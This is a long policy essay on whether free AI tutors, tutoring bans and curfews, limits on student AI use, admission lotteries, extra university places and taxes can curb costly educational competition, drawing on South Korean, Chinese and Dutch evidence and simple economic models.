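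The textbooks lost their official status after only five months, too soon to tell whether they worked. Their failure is better evidence of the political risks of a national program. Publishers had hired developers and invested heavily because they expected the textbooks to be mandatory. Several have now cut staff, according to *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026). One of them, Visang Education, spent 37% less on research in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, even though its sales and profits rose. Fewer Korean companies may be willing to build an AI tutor if the government wants one for every pupil in future.

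### Free plans and what happens when they end

AI companies have also given students free access to paid plans, usually for a limited time. OpenAI made ChatGPT Plus free for American and Canadian college students during the spring 2025 exam season. That August, Google offered a free year of its $20-a-month plan to university students in several countries, including the United States and South Korea.

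When such an offer ends, students must start paying or return to the free version. Richer students can more easily afford to keep paying, so the offer equalises access only while it lasts. The offer may also make parents willing to pay more afterwards, since parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments valued a paid plan more when more teenagers used AI. But the average parent still would not pay full price, so most students would probably return to the free version. They would not lose much, unless the offer ended just before an exam or halfway through a long project.

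Governments that depend on these companies face a similar problem. AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from ethicists at the University of Tartu, who warned that a supplier could raise its prices and strain the state budget, or that the service could fail and disrupt lessons. Estonia could build its own system, but they thought it might be worse and less secure. Their list of twelve risks does not include the possibility that families might respond to free AI by buying more help.

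South Korea now plans to help pay for commercial AI subscriptions, but for university students rather than schoolchildren. The education ministry will give universities about 20 billion won ($15.1 million) for subscriptions in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026). Universities will pay part of the cost, with larger subsidies for those that have little money, such as small private universities outside the Seoul area.

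At $20 a month, the government's share would buy a year's subscription for about 63,000 students, or fewer than 400 at each of the 167 universities that have expressed interest. Universities will therefore need large discounts or a lot of their own money to cover everyone. These students are already at university, so the program can affect competition for grades and jobs but not for admission.

### Who uses a free tutor

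Giving students a tutor does not mean they will use it. South Korean students rank first in the world for access to digital technology but last of 43 countries for using it (김, 2026, *韓 학생, 디지털 접근성 세계 1위…활용도 43개국 중 최하위*).

Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 study by Robinson and colleagues which found that when families have to sign up for an educational resource, advantaged families are more likely to do so. A free but optional tutor could therefore widen the gap it was meant to close. Oreopoulos and Low also cite what Holt called the "5 percent problem", that educational software often works best for a small group of students who choose to use it heavily.

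Suppose one student in twenty uses a free tutor heavily and gains 0.3 SD, while the rest hardly open it. The average gain is 0.015 SD, which most trials would be too small to detect. But a heavy user who would otherwise have scored at the median rises to about the 62nd percentile. The program gives those students an advantage in admissions while barely raising average skill. Heavy users also tend to be more motivated, so some of their apparent gain may not come from the software.

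Schools can avoid much of this by using the tutor in timetabled lessons. The median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year. The Tennessee schools used it in compulsory daily remedial sessions, and students practised for about 30 minutes a week more than they otherwise would have. In the second year, those who stayed in the programme practised for more than 45 minutes a week. Students did not need a parent to sign them up, and the sessions did not lengthen the school day.

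Timetabling is less effective at getting students to ask for help, which most of the Tennessee students rarely did. Teachers can help with this. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research which found that training and supporting teachers raised both use of educational software and achievement. Estonia's decision to train basic school teachers before giving pupils the app therefore seems sensible.

The benefit of lessons with an AI tutor also depends on what they replace. Students gain if the tutor replaces a weak lesson, but they may not if it replaces a good teacher. Even if all students get equal time with a tutor at school, richer families can still add more in the evening.

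### Why Korean tutoring spending fell in 2025

South Korea offers a test of whether free teaching can replace paid tutoring, although not with AI. Spending on private education fell by 5.7% in 2025, the first fall since 2020, when pandemic restrictions closed academies. The education ministry credited after-school classes in elementary schools and EBS lectures for older students, according to Asiae's *Last Year, Private Education Costs Totaled 27.5 Trillion Won* (2026). The Financial News reported that the main teachers' federation instead blamed stagnant incomes and high prices, which it said had forced more families to give up lessons.

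Spending per student fell by 3.5%, so the drop in student numbers accounts for roughly two fifths of the total fall. The rest came from more students taking no lessons, since average spending among those who took them rose by 2.0%, slightly less than inflation.

| School level | Change in total spending | Change in spending per student | Change in participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | −7.9% | −2.1% | −3.3 points |
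| Middle | −3.2% | −5.9% | −5.0 points |
| High | −4.3% | −4.0% | −4.3 points |

These figures do not fit the ministry's explanation very well. Total spending fell most in elementary schools, where the ministry credits after-school classes, but this was mostly because there were fewer pupils, and spending per pupil fell least there. Spending rose by more than 3% among students in the last two years of high school, who have the most use for EBS's exam lectures.

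Participation fell about twice as much among the poorest students as among the richest. The federation takes this as evidence that poorer families could no longer afford lessons. It could also support the ministry's explanation, because families who struggle to pay gain the most from switching to free classes. The federation's explanation seems more likely, but a survey that followed the students who stopped taking paid lessons would be much better evidence. If they moved to free lessons that taught them equally well, their families saved money without hurting the students' chances, but if they stopped taking lessons altogether, the competition became less fair.

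The same problem would arise if spending on paid lessons fell after a government gave every student an AI tutor. To judge the program, researchers would need to know whether the students who gave up those lessons used the AI tutor instead, and whether their scores fell.

### For everyone or only for poorer students

A government could also give AI tutors only to poorer students. Suppose every student in the richer half has a human tutor, who raises their score by 0.3 SD, and nobody in the poorer half has one. An AI tutor adds 0.2 SD for a student without a human tutor and 0.1 SD for a student with one. Suppose also that the two halves would score equally without tutoring, and that one student in five gets a place.

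| Who gets free AI | Average gain from all tutoring | Richer half's share of places | Families' spending on tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.15 SD | 60% | Unchanged |
| The poorer half | 0.25 SD | 53% | Unchanged |
| Everyone, and richer families keep their human tutors | 0.30 SD | 57% | Unchanged |
| Everyone, and richer families drop their human tutors | 0.20 SD | 50% | Falls to zero |

If richer families keep their human tutors, students learn the most when everyone gets an AI tutor, but admissions are fairer when only the poorer half gets one. Families save money only if the AI replaces human tutors, and students then learn less than under either of those programs. The saving might not last, because a family that rehired its human tutor would put its child 0.2 SD ahead of everyone else. But the family has less reason to pay for a human tutor than it did before the AI arrived, when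 one was worth 0.3 SD.

A government can hardly keep AI tutors from richer students, because anyone can use a capable chatbot for free. Targeting would also save little money, because the software is so cheap. Targeting makes more sense for help that is expensive and scarce, such as supervised study rooms and human tutors. At the American prices, a school with 1,000 students could give all of them an AI tutor for $15,000 a year, which would pay for human tutoring for only about twelve. The school could spend any remaining money on staff to sit with the students who would otherwise ignore the software. The study by Gurung and colleagues suggests that short visits may be enough, so a few staff could help many of these students.

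## Bans and limits on tutoring and on AI

Free AI tutors can make competition for university places fairer, but they give students no reason to study less, whereas a limit that applies to every family might. In the two-student contest described earlier, each student puts in 5 units of effort, a burden of 12.5, for an even chance of a place worth 100. If a law capped effort at 2 units, each student would still have an even chance, but the burden would fall to 2. Without the law, a student who cut back to 2 units alone would lose more often.

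The law also gives each student a reason to break it. If B obeys it and A doesn't, A's best choice is about 4.7 units, which gives A a 63% chance of winning the place.

| | A's expected value after costs | B's expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Both obey the limit | 48 | 48 |
| Only B obeys | 52.2 | 34.7 |

When A cheats, B is worse off than with no law. Together they still spend much less than before (about 13, down from 25), so a law that some families evade can reduce waste while making the contest less fair.

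The possible savings are large. In Kim's model of South Korea, the contest for preferred jobs takes up 5% of household income. But no law can stop only the positional part of tutoring, because the same lesson can both teach chemistry and raise a student's rank. In the version of the contest where students also learn, a complete ban leaves each student better off by 8 if a unit of effort teaches something worth 3, but worse off by 37.5 if it teaches something worth 10.

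### South Korea's ban on tutoring

Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power in South Korea in 1980, banned private tutoring almost immediately. He wanted to give poor children an equal chance and relieve parents of the cost, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Many parents kept paying for tutoring. *When One Door Closes* (Choi and Choi, 2015) describes a black market in which tutors charged extra for the risk of getting caught, so only some families could afford lessons. In 1998 the president of Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious, resigned after it came out that his wife had arranged illegal tutoring for their daughter's entrance exam.

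By then the government had relaxed the ban to let university students and licensed academies, known as hagwon, give lessons. The number of hagwon grew from 381 in 1980 to 14,043 in 2000, and their enrolment from 118,000 to nearly 1.4 million. The Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban in April 2000, ruling that it "infringes upon the basic rights of the people to educate their children."

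Choi and Choi think the ban probably made opportunities less equal, but there is some evidence against this. Jang, Han and Yeo (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Private Tutoring Prohibition Policy and Class Mobility*, found that Koreans who grew up under the ban moved between social classes more than earlier generations did, even after allowing for the abolition of middle school entrance exams. They suspect that several policies worked together, including the end of selection at many high schools. The case for the ban would be much stronger if mobility fell again once tutoring was legal, but they lacked the data to compare this generation with later ones.

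Both accounts could be right about different families. A black market gives an advantage to the few who can pay its prices and are willing to break the ban. But if most comfortable families obeyed, a much larger group lost an advantage over poor families. In Hyunjae Kang's model, removing all of parents' spending halves the link between parents' and children's positions in the income ranking. A ban that some families evade would have a smaller effect, but it might still weaken the link.

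### Closing the academies at night

After the ruling, South Korea turned to limiting the opening hours of hagwon. A 2006 law gave regional education offices more power over hagwon, and by 2009 every office had set a closing time. Hagwon in Seoul had to close at 10 p.m., while those in many regions could teach high school students until midnight. The government paid people to report hagwon that stayed open past the limit.

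The Constitutional Court upheld these curfews in 2009 and again in 2016. *On the legal reasoning involving private education in the Constitutional Court* argues that the judges had reversed their position, from treating private education as a matter for families in 2000 to later accepting that the state could step in to protect children's sleep. A closing time is easier to enforce than a ban, because an inspector can see whether an academy's lights are on at eleven, while a tutor in a family's living room is much harder to find.

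Choi and Choi tested the curfews with government survey data on 190,276 middle and high school students from 2009 to 2012. They compared regions that moved to an earlier closing time with regions that didn't. Spending on hagwon fell among high school students, but neither total spending on tutoring nor the time students spent on it clearly changed. The estimated change in time was a fall of about five minutes a week, with a margin of error from 17 minutes less to 7 minutes more.

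Some families seem to have replaced late classes with one-to-one or small-group lessons, which cost more. The figures are too weak to support Choi and Choi's claim of "clear evidence" that poorer families did this most. They base it on a statistically significant rise in spending on such lessons among poorer families but not richer ones. But the result for poorer families only just passes a lenient test of significance, and the estimate for richer families is nearly as large, so the difference between the two could easily be chance.

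The curfews may still have done some good. High school students in regions with stricter curfews seem to have slept longer and spent more time online for purposes other than study. The policy was meant partly to protect children's health, so extra sleep is a success even if families spend as much on tutoring as before.

de Silva (2021) used the curfews for a different purpose, to estimate what tutoring achieves. The method works only if curfews reduce spending, and an earlier version, de Silva (2016), in *Essays on the economics of education and fertility*, reports that they did, even when academies could stay open until 10 p.m. This conflicts with Choi and Choi's result. One possible reason is that Choi and Choi measured the effect of tightening curfews that already existed, mostly by two hours or less.

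Tutoring had an average effect on college entry close to zero, and it clearly benefited only the children of less educated parents. Their families spent much less on tutoring, so the curfews probably took away some of their first few hours a week, while other students lost a tenth hour. The thesis also found that tutoring made students more likely to complete a four-year degree and to have a job. Those benefits may come from skill or from getting into a better university, so they don't show how much of the tutoring was productive.

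These results support limiting heavy use rather than banning tutoring altogether. A weekly cap on hours would prevent a tenth hour of tutoring while still allowing a second. To enforce it, however, inspectors would have to add up each child's lessons across several academies and private tutors. A closing time is a cruder limit, but inspectors can check it.

South Korea's newest limit, in force since 1 October 2026, bars academies from using tests or interviews to place preschoolers, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't bans private academies' placement tests for young children* (2026). This could remove one reason to prepare a four-year-old for an entrance test. But the penalty for a first offence is 1 million won ($735), about what the richest families spend on one child's lessons in six weeks. Academies may also assess children through observation or interviews after enrolment if the parents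 agree, so they could admit every child and sort them later.

### China's double reduction

China went much further in July 2021 with its "double reduction" policy, which limited homework and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects nationwide. Existing companies had to become nonprofits or leave the market, according to VoxChina's *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*. The Japan Times (2023) puts the industry's size at $100 billion before the ban, which drove some companies into bankruptcy.

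Average household spending on academic tutoring fell afterwards, from 2,454 yuan in 2021 to 1,508 yuan in 2022, according to Caixin Global (2026). Tutoring's share of the education budget fell from 14.6% to 7.9%, then rose to 9% in 2023. Some money went to non-academic lessons such as arts and sports, whose share rose from 4.9% in 2017 to 8.1% in 2023.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on tutoring could not have made schooling cheap in China. Stanford SCCEI's *The High Cost of Education in China* reports that families spend an average of 8,464 yuan a year on education, or 17.1% of their income, and that most of this goes on costs at school. Only about 12%, or roughly 1,000 yuan a year, goes on tutoring.

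The averages also combine very different results for richer and poorer families. Richer families kept access to tutoring through expensive underground services, and the gap in education spending between them and poorer families widened, according to Caixin Global (2024). More students joined after-school classes at their own schools, but these classes also mainly benefited the richest families.

A finance executive who used to pay 300 yuan an hour for her son's lessons now pays 450, according to The Straits Times' *High Stakes, High Cost* (2024). Parents blamed the higher prices on a shortage of teachers and the fear of being caught. *Fertility is a collective action problem. Can it be tackled with taxation?* notes that some tutors disguise their classes as housekeeping.

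Where tutoring is banned, families can have trouble finding a tutor as well as paying for one, because illegal tutors can't advertise. The Star's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs* (2023) describes a Shanghai mother who hired a home tutor for every weekday after her daughter's small classes closed. A mother from a county in northern Guangdong told the South China Morning Post that she had no way to reach such tutors and couldn't have afforded them anyway. A legal market would have let her find a tutor, but she still couldn't have paid for one.

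Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, use their own household survey and an index of how strictly officials enforced the policy. They find that the policy increased both the number of children in tutoring and what families spent on it. Parents also spent more time helping with schoolwork. Low-income families suffered most, and their children's results got worse.

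This is compatible with the fall in average spending. If spending fell from 2,400 yuan to 1,400 where enforcement was lax and to 1,600 where it was strict, the national average would fall, but comparing the two kinds of place would show that strict enforcement raised spending by 200 yuan. Lockdowns in many Chinese cities in 2022 could have caused part of the general fall. Parents may also be reluctant to report illegal lessons in a survey. It is therefore uncertain whether the ban reduced total spending, but the evidence that it hurt poorer families more is fairly consistent.

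The effect on parents' time matters because inspectors can't stop this form of competition. When a class closes and the school sets less homework, a parent with a degree and a free evening can teach the child at home. Families can also compete by spending their tutoring money on a flat near a good school, which poor families can't afford. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026), a study of tutoring and housing in Seoul, cites research finding that the double reduction raised property values in China's high-quality school districts.

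Caixin Global reported in 2026 that many Chinese parents had moved from cram schools to learning tablets and other AI devices. The 2021 rules shut down companies that sold classes, and a tablet doesn't need a classroom or a teacher. If the devices teach well, this shift may be the most encouraging result of the ban, because a family that could never find an underground tutor can buy a tablet in a shop. The shift also makes the ban less effective at freeing children's evenings.

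### Limits on students' use of AI

Several early bans on AI in schools did not last. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May. Most Australian states blocked it in public schools the same year, while private schools could decide for themselves. From 2024, a national framework let all schools use AI under common rules. The blocks never covered phones or home computers. In Australia, they left public school students without help in class that some private school students had.

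China has tried to set different rules for different ages and uses. Guidelines from its education ministry in May 2025 bar primary school pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own, though teachers can use them in class. Older students have more freedom, but they may not hand in AI-generated work as their own. The earlier double reduction policy banned online tutoring companies from offering "photo search", in which a student photographs a problem and gets the solution, because it discouraged independent thinking.

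That rule was close to a ban on AI assistants that still allowed AI tutors, but it didn't keep such assistants off the market. By 2025 China's most popular general chatbots could solve a problem from a photo. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot turned that function off during exam hours for that June's gaokao, the university entrance exam.

Blocking AI during an exam is much easier than policing its use in homework. The block lasts a few hours, involves only a handful of companies, and supports invigilators who already keep phones out of the room. A candidate who got a phone past them could still use a downloaded model, which no company can switch off. The main drawback is that everyone else loses the function too, including university students who wanted it for their own work that week. The block protects the exam from assistants, but candidates can still prepare with a tutor for the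 rest of the year.

AI companies also set age limits. In 2025 OpenAI's terms required ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until 18, while Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be at least 18. These rules mainly concern safety and privacy, and teenagers can easily evade them by giving a false age or using a parent's account. Many of the parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments wanted a Claude subscription for their teenager.

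People can also get around national blocks. When ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for most of April 2023 because of a privacy dispute, Italians searched much more for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country. Anyone who could install one could use ChatGPT again within minutes.

There is little direct evidence on how any of these limits affected learning. The closest is the trial in Türkiye, where practising with an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores. A school that kept assistants out of maths practice might therefore see better exam results. However, the trial controlled access during practice sessions in class, and a school can't control access at home.

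### Who could evade a ban on AI

A ban on AI would probably favour the rich for a different reason than a ban on human tutoring does. Underground tutors are expensive because teachers are scarce and take a legal risk. An AI ban would create no such shortage, and poor families could evade it almost as cheaply as rich ones by using a free chatbot through a VPN. Children whose parents obeyed the law, or who didn't know how to get around it, would lose out to children who kept using AI, whatever their families' incomes.

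The larger problem is that a ban on AI tutors would remove the cheap form of help and leave the expensive one, human tutors. Take the earlier example, in which everyone has an AI tutor and the richer half also keep their human tutors. Even if everyone obeyed the ban, students would learn less and the contest would become less fair. The average gain from tutoring would fall from 0.30 SD to 0.15 SD, and the richer half's share of places would rise from 57% to 60%.

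A government could avoid this by banning human tutoring as well, but tutoring continued when South Korea and China tried that. AI would also weaken such a ban, or a curfew on academies, because students could still use an AI tutor on their phones, even after South Korea's hagwons close at ten.

The case for a ban is much stronger when a product raises grades without teaching anything. Roache asked those who wanted to ban study drugs to explain how the drugs differed from a private tutor. An assistant that writes a student's essay clearly differs from a tutor, since the student may end up knowing less. Many parents who let their own teenagers use AI would prefer a rule that stopped everyone from using it, and that preference makes sense for this kind of use.

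Bans on AI are hard to enforce. More than half of the applicants in Isley and colleagues' study appear to have broken a ban on AI-written essays. When so many people break a rule, honest students are worse off than they would be without it, like B in the table, unless selectors can spot AI writing much more reliably than those admissions officers did.

### Narrower rules

During lessons, a school can block general assistants on its own computers and provide an AI tutor that prompts students for an attempt before it helps. In Sierra Leone, teacher-led lessons built around AI raised scores, so banning AI from the classroom altogether would give up a benefit. A filter won't be perfect, because ChatGPT's study mode has produced text that students could copy, but a teacher walking around the room can catch much of the copying it misses.

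Schools can't enforce the same rule at home, but they can give students a reason to follow it by basing grades on supervised work. A student who lets an assistant do the practice then gains nothing from it, so the rule doesn't depend on catching anyone. Students also remain free to use an assistant for things that don't affect their grades, such as a personal coding project.

Limits based on age are also reasonable. A seven-year-old learning to write has little use for a machine that writes, and won't need experience with one at work for many years. But a 17-year-old may need that experience within months, and a ban could leave students who don't get practice with AI at home behind those who do. China's guidelines roughly follow this pattern, with the strictest limits for the youngest pupils.

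None of these rules limits how long students study. OpenAI has partly addressed this since September 2025 by letting parents set quiet hours when their teenager can't use ChatGPT. But a parent who does this alone is in the same position as a family that stops buying tutoring alone, because the child sleeps more but still faces the same admission cutoff.

A government could instead require AI companies to apply the same quiet hours to every minor. South Korea tried this with online games, barring children under 16 from playing between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 until the end of 2021. Some children got around the ban by logging in with their parents' identity numbers. Students could do the same with AI, or study from books, and ambitious parents might let them use their accounts. A night-time limit on AI would still be worth testing, because students could use an AI tutor all afternoon and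 evening. If most students kept to the limit and slept, the score needed for admission would fall a little, and they would be at less of a disadvantage to the few who stayed up.

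## Lotteries, extra places and taxes

A government could make competing less worthwhile instead of intervening in tutoring or AI. If a coin toss decided half the time which of the two students got the place, an extra unit of effort would add half as much to a student's chance of winning. Each would do 2.5 units instead of 5, and the burden on each would fall from 12.5 to about 3, with the odds still even. If only one student had AI, the coin toss would also cut that student's chance of winning from 71% to 56%.

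Adding places would make them less scarce, and a tax would make competing for them more expensive. Dongwoo Kim compares lotteries, extra places and taxes in his model of South Korea, where the main outcome is the number of children per couple.

### A lottery for good jobs

Kim's most extreme policy gives every child an 18% chance of a preferred job, whatever their score. The table compares it with the current contest and with an imaginary exam that rewards only skill. Examiners could not set such an exam because they see only the total score.

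| | Current contest | Full lottery | Exam that rewards only skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive education, share of income | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Positional spending, share of income | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Output per unit of labour (current = 100) | 100 | 99.3 | 101.0 |
| Children per couple | 1.85 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

The lottery raises average welfare by the equivalent of a 16.3% increase in consumption. Poorer families gain most, while the richest fifth lose because their money had bought their children a better chance of a place.

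The 16.3% welfare gain is much less secure than it looks. Families save only 5% of their income, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere. The largest part comes from couples having more children, each of whom still has an 18% chance of a preferred job. That assumes the number of preferred jobs grows with the number of children. If it stays fixed, welfare falls by 19.8%. The gain also disappears if preferred jobs become just 3.9% less valuable when assigned by lottery, for example because doctors lose some of their prestige. But the figure leaves out the time children would get back, and counting it would make the gain far larger.

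The small loss of output depends on a different assumption, that most tutoring is positional. In Kim's model, extra spending on education adds very little skill, so little output is lost when families stop competing. Kim also tried the much larger effect of education that economists usually assume, but the model then fitted Korean wages and spending worse. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Competition for Colleage Admissions* (2024) likewise finds that competition causes substantial overspending when preparation adds little to workers' skills. In a later version of Hyunjae Kang's model, which Kim cites, competition accounts for 77% of tutoring spending in secondary school, almost the same as Kim's positional share. But tutoring can build skill in Kang's model, so spending that competition causes isn't necessarily wasted.

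All these estimates are for human tutoring. If AI tutors teach more per hour, as some trials suggest, a lottery that discouraged their use would reduce output by more than 0.7%.

### Drawing lots among qualified applicants

Kim accepts that a full lottery would be hard to introduce. He also simulates a qualified lottery, in which everyone above a threshold score enters a draw.

| Share of children who qualify | Chance for each who qualifies | Spending on the contest, share of income | Families who compete |
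|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (no lottery) | 100% | 5.0% | 81% |
| 25% | 74% | 5.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 37% | 5.5% | 92% |
| 70% | 26% | 4.8% | 95% |
| 85% | 22% | 4.1% | 94% |
| 100% (full lottery) | 18% | 0% | 0% |

A narrow lottery makes the race slightly worse, partly because weaker applicants start to compete while strong ones ease off. In the earlier example, where one child in five gets a place and luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, one more point adds 2.8 percentage points to an average applicant's chance of a place. If the top half qualify for a draw instead, it adds only 1.6. For an applicant 10 points weaker, the draw raises the value of a point from 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, because the threshold is now within reach.

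Even when 85% of children qualify, families still spend four fifths of what they spend now, because they want to keep their children out of the bottom 15%. Welfare rises by 8.8%, about half as much as under the full lottery, and output falls by 1.2%. Similarly, in Kang's later model, drawing lots only among students above the cutoff for a tier of colleges reduces tutoring spending by just 7% to 11%.

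### Medical school lotteries in the Netherlands

The Netherlands introduced a national lottery for medical school places in 1972 (ten Cate, 2021, *의학교육 수련생 선발을 위한 추첨 활용의 논리적 근거*). In its later years, applicants who averaged at least 8 out of 10 in their final exams skipped the lottery and got in automatically (NFU, *Decentralised selection*). This exemption partly answers the complaint that lotteries are unfair to the best candidates, but it also gives a student averaging 7.9 a strong reason to pay for a tutor.

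The lottery ended in 2017 because politicians wanted talent and motivation, not chance, to decide who got in, according to Cursor's *Lottery system returns to higher education*. Medical schools then chose students by their CVs, motivation letters and test scores. Critics say this favours families who can pay for tutoring or arrange an internship. IamExpat's *Dutch universities implement lottery system to increase diversity of medical students* reported that universities have been free to draw lots again since 2023, and that eight medical schools told the newspaper Trouw they planned to do so at least partly.

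It isn't clear that selection produced better students. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system* reports that researchers in Groningen found similar results for students admitted by selection and by lot, while Maastricht University found that selected students did better. Selection did lead to some obvious waste, as more than forty students said they had deliberately repeated a school year to raise their grades.

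A lottery also can't help students who never apply. *네덜란드 보건의료전문직 교육 선발은 기회의 불평등을 유발하고 학생 다양성을 감소시키지만* (2022) concludes that selection made Dutch health courses less diverse but that lotteries are not the answer. Students who don't know anyone in medicine may lack the confidence to apply.

The Dutch experience suggests that a country can choose its doctors partly by lot for decades without an obvious decline in quality. It is much weaker evidence that lotteries limit an arms race, because these comparisons cover students' results but not what their families spent on preparation.

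### Moving the race to the next gate

South Korea already assigns pupils to middle schools by lottery within each residential district, and many regions assign pupils to high schools in a similar way. This removed most of the reason to cram for a place at a particular school. But the university entrance exam remained, and tutoring continued.

A later reform, South Korea's Free Learning Semester, had a similar problem. It gave middle school pupils a semester without written exams. In *Impact of the Free Learning Semester (FLS) on Private-Tutoring Investment*, Park used survey data on 178,213 pupils and found no meaningful effect on tutoring overall. But among families earning more than 6 million won a month, participation rose by 15.2 percentage points and spending by 1.79 million won a year. These parents apparently used the break from exams to get their children ahead for later exams.

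A school lottery within each district also leaves families free to pay more to buy or rent homes near Seoul's exam academies. *Priced In or Bet On?* estimates this premium.

Kim's full lottery avoids the problem only because it allocates the jobs themselves. If universities drew lots but employers didn't, a degree from a famous university would be weaker evidence of a graduate's ability, and employers would rely more on their own tests. Students might then spend their early twenties preparing for those tests. That could still be an improvement, because twelve-year-olds would have free evenings again and an employer's test may be closer to the work. But a lottery for university places alone would save much less than 5% of income.

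### Guaranteed places for the top of each school

Since 1998 Texas has guaranteed places at its public universities to students near the top of their high school class, originally the top tenth. Students compete for these places with their classmates instead of with the whole state. If a rich school gives every pupil a tutor who raises scores by 0.3 SD, its pupils learn more but win no more guaranteed places. The guarantee protects students at poor schools from an advantage that richer schools can buy.

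It doesn't protect them from richer classmates, and the race inside each school may be more personal, since pupils know whom they have to beat. A family can also improve its child's rank by moving to a weaker school. South Korea's regional quotas for medical school create a similar incentive. Officials linked the quotas to a 14.9% rise in private education spending outside the Seoul area in 2024, and Asia News Network's *Private education spending hits record high in South Korea* reported that more families were moving there to become eligible.

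Such quotas can still change who gets in. *의대 정원 절반 지방학생 몫⋯서울 학생 문 좁아진다* (정, 2026) reports that 1,734 of 3,508 medical school places for 2027, or 49%, go to students from the provinces. Early applications to the eight medical schools in the Seoul area fell to a ten-year low, according to Edaily's *서울지역 의대 수시지원 10년새 최저…이유 봤더니* (2026).

### South Korea's extra medical school places

Extra places can attract extra competitors, even though adding places seems the most direct way to make them less scarce. In February 2024, the South Korean government announced 2,000 more medical school places a year, on top of an intake of 3,058 that had hardly changed for almost two decades. The Japan Times (2024) reported that large cram schools set up new courses and some top students turned from semiconductor engineering to medicine. The Korea Times (2024) reported that a primary school teacher and a Seoul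 National University graduate who had just started a job were among those who asked a cram school about switching to medicine.

Jongro Academy, one of these cram schools, expected the number of people preparing for medical school to rise by more than 6,000, to 15,851. If so, the extra places would hardly have improved anyone's chances, raising the number of places for every 100 candidates from about 31 to 32. Choi (2024) reported in *South Korea’s medical schools to increase up to 1,509 seats for 2025* that the government in the end added only about 1,500 places for 2025, which makes 29 for every 100 candidates on the same forecast. A cram school has an interest in predicting high demand, but the basic point holds even if the forecast was somewhat too high.

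That year 161,784 people who had already left school registered for the university entrance exam, the most since the 2004 academic year, according to Kim. A survey found 89 academies selling 136 medical school courses for primary pupils. These courses are clearer evidence of a response than the number of repeat candidates, which also depends on other things. More than 160,000 repeat candidates were expected again in 2026, partly because of a coming change to the exam and an unusually large birth cohort, according to The Asia Business Daily's *College Admissions Set to Shift Under "Regional Doctor System"*.

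Times Higher Education's *Korea offers to revoke medical school expansion to end strike* (2025) reported that doctors and medical students opposed the expansion with long strikes, and that in March 2025 the government offered to cancel it if they came back. The intake returned to 3,058 for 2026. A family that had moved to the provinces or enrolled a ten-year-old in a course to prepare for medical school had prepared for places that no longer existed.

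The government is now trying again with a different kind of place. The 490 new places for 2027 require graduates to work in a particular region for ten years, according to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea’s 490 Regional Doctor Seats Begin a Longer Route to Care* (2026). The obligation makes these places less attractive, which may ease the competition for them. If it reduced the value of a place from 100 to 80 in the two-student contest, each student's burden would fall from 12.5 to 8. However, ordinary places in the main admissions round have become scarcer, as Edaily's *의대 492명 증원에도 정시 일반·지역인재전형 선발 되레 축소* (2026) reported, so students who won't accept the obligation face a harder contest.

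### When more places reduce the race

The effect of extra places depends on how good they are. Kim simulates raising the share of children who get preferred jobs from 18% to 50%. If every new job is as good as the old ones, couples have 0.27 more children on average. If the new jobs mostly divide up the same total prestige and security, the increase is only 0.04. In this second case, expansions of up to 30% slightly lower the birth rate, because they draw in more competitors while adding little prestige or security.

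Kang is more optimistic about extra university places. In his model, 50% more places at elite colleges cut spending on tutoring by about a quarter. But a fall in the number of young people, which would roughly halve the number of students per place by 2033, hardly reduces this spending. Fewer applicants should also make places easier to get, but Kang argues that a smaller generation leaves the advantage of an elite degree intact, so parents still want one for their child.

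Better alternatives reduce that advantage directly. In Kim's model, families would spend 1.5% of their income on the contest instead of 5.0% if preferred jobs offered only higher pay and no extra security or prestige. Making other jobs more secure could therefore do more than adding a few places at the top. South Korea is also planning more support for its regional national universities, including free tuition. Nine of them had 5.68 applicants per place in the main admissions round for 2026, a five-year high, according to *Competition for regional national universities hits 5-year high amid free tuition push* (Park, 2026). That is a good sign if these applicants would otherwise have competed for places in Seoul, but the ratio alone can't show whether they would have.

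### Taxing tutoring

A tax should reduce wasteful effort by making it more expensive. If a government could tax all the costs in the two-student contest at 20%, each student would do 4.2 units instead of 5. The burden would fall from 12.5 to 8.7, and each would pay 1.7 in tax, which the government could give back. But the government can tax only fees, not the time a child spends studying. If fees make up half the cost, the burden would fall only to 10.3.

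Kim finds that taxes of 10% or 20% on private education change the birth rate by less than 0.002 children per couple. Even a hypothetical tax on positional spending alone does no better. When every family spends less, the admission cutoff falls too, so each child has to compete as before. The government returns the revenue equally to all households, so parents get no more of it for having another child. Paying the revenue out per child instead raises the birth rate by only 0.003. At 20%, either tax raises average welfare by about 0.6%.

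Seongeun Kim and colleagues reach a more favourable result when their model assumes that parents care how their child compares with others. In that version, a 22% tax on education, combined with moderate payments to parents, is best for the current generation. The next generation does less well, because all education in that version builds skill and the tax reduces education. In the version where parents compete for college places, a 20% tax lowers the birth rate by 1%. The tax weakens the competition but also makes each child's education more expensive, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

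Both models of competition for places suggest that a tax is a poor way to raise the birth rate, but it could still curb an arms race. In the college version of Seongeun Kim and colleagues' model, the same 20% tax cuts education spending as a share of income by nearly a fifth. Whether this is good depends on how much of the lost tutoring was productive.

### Would students still learn?

The most common objection to a lottery is that students who can't improve their chances will stop working. In Kim's model, spending on productive education instead rises slightly. But the families in the model already value skill for its own sake, and exams were prompting them to buy very little of it.

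In the two-student contest, a lottery can help even when the learning is valuable. In the earlier example, where a unit of effort teaches something worth 10, a lottery would leave students working only for the learning. They would do 10 units instead of 15 and gain 50 instead of 37.5, not counting the value of the place.

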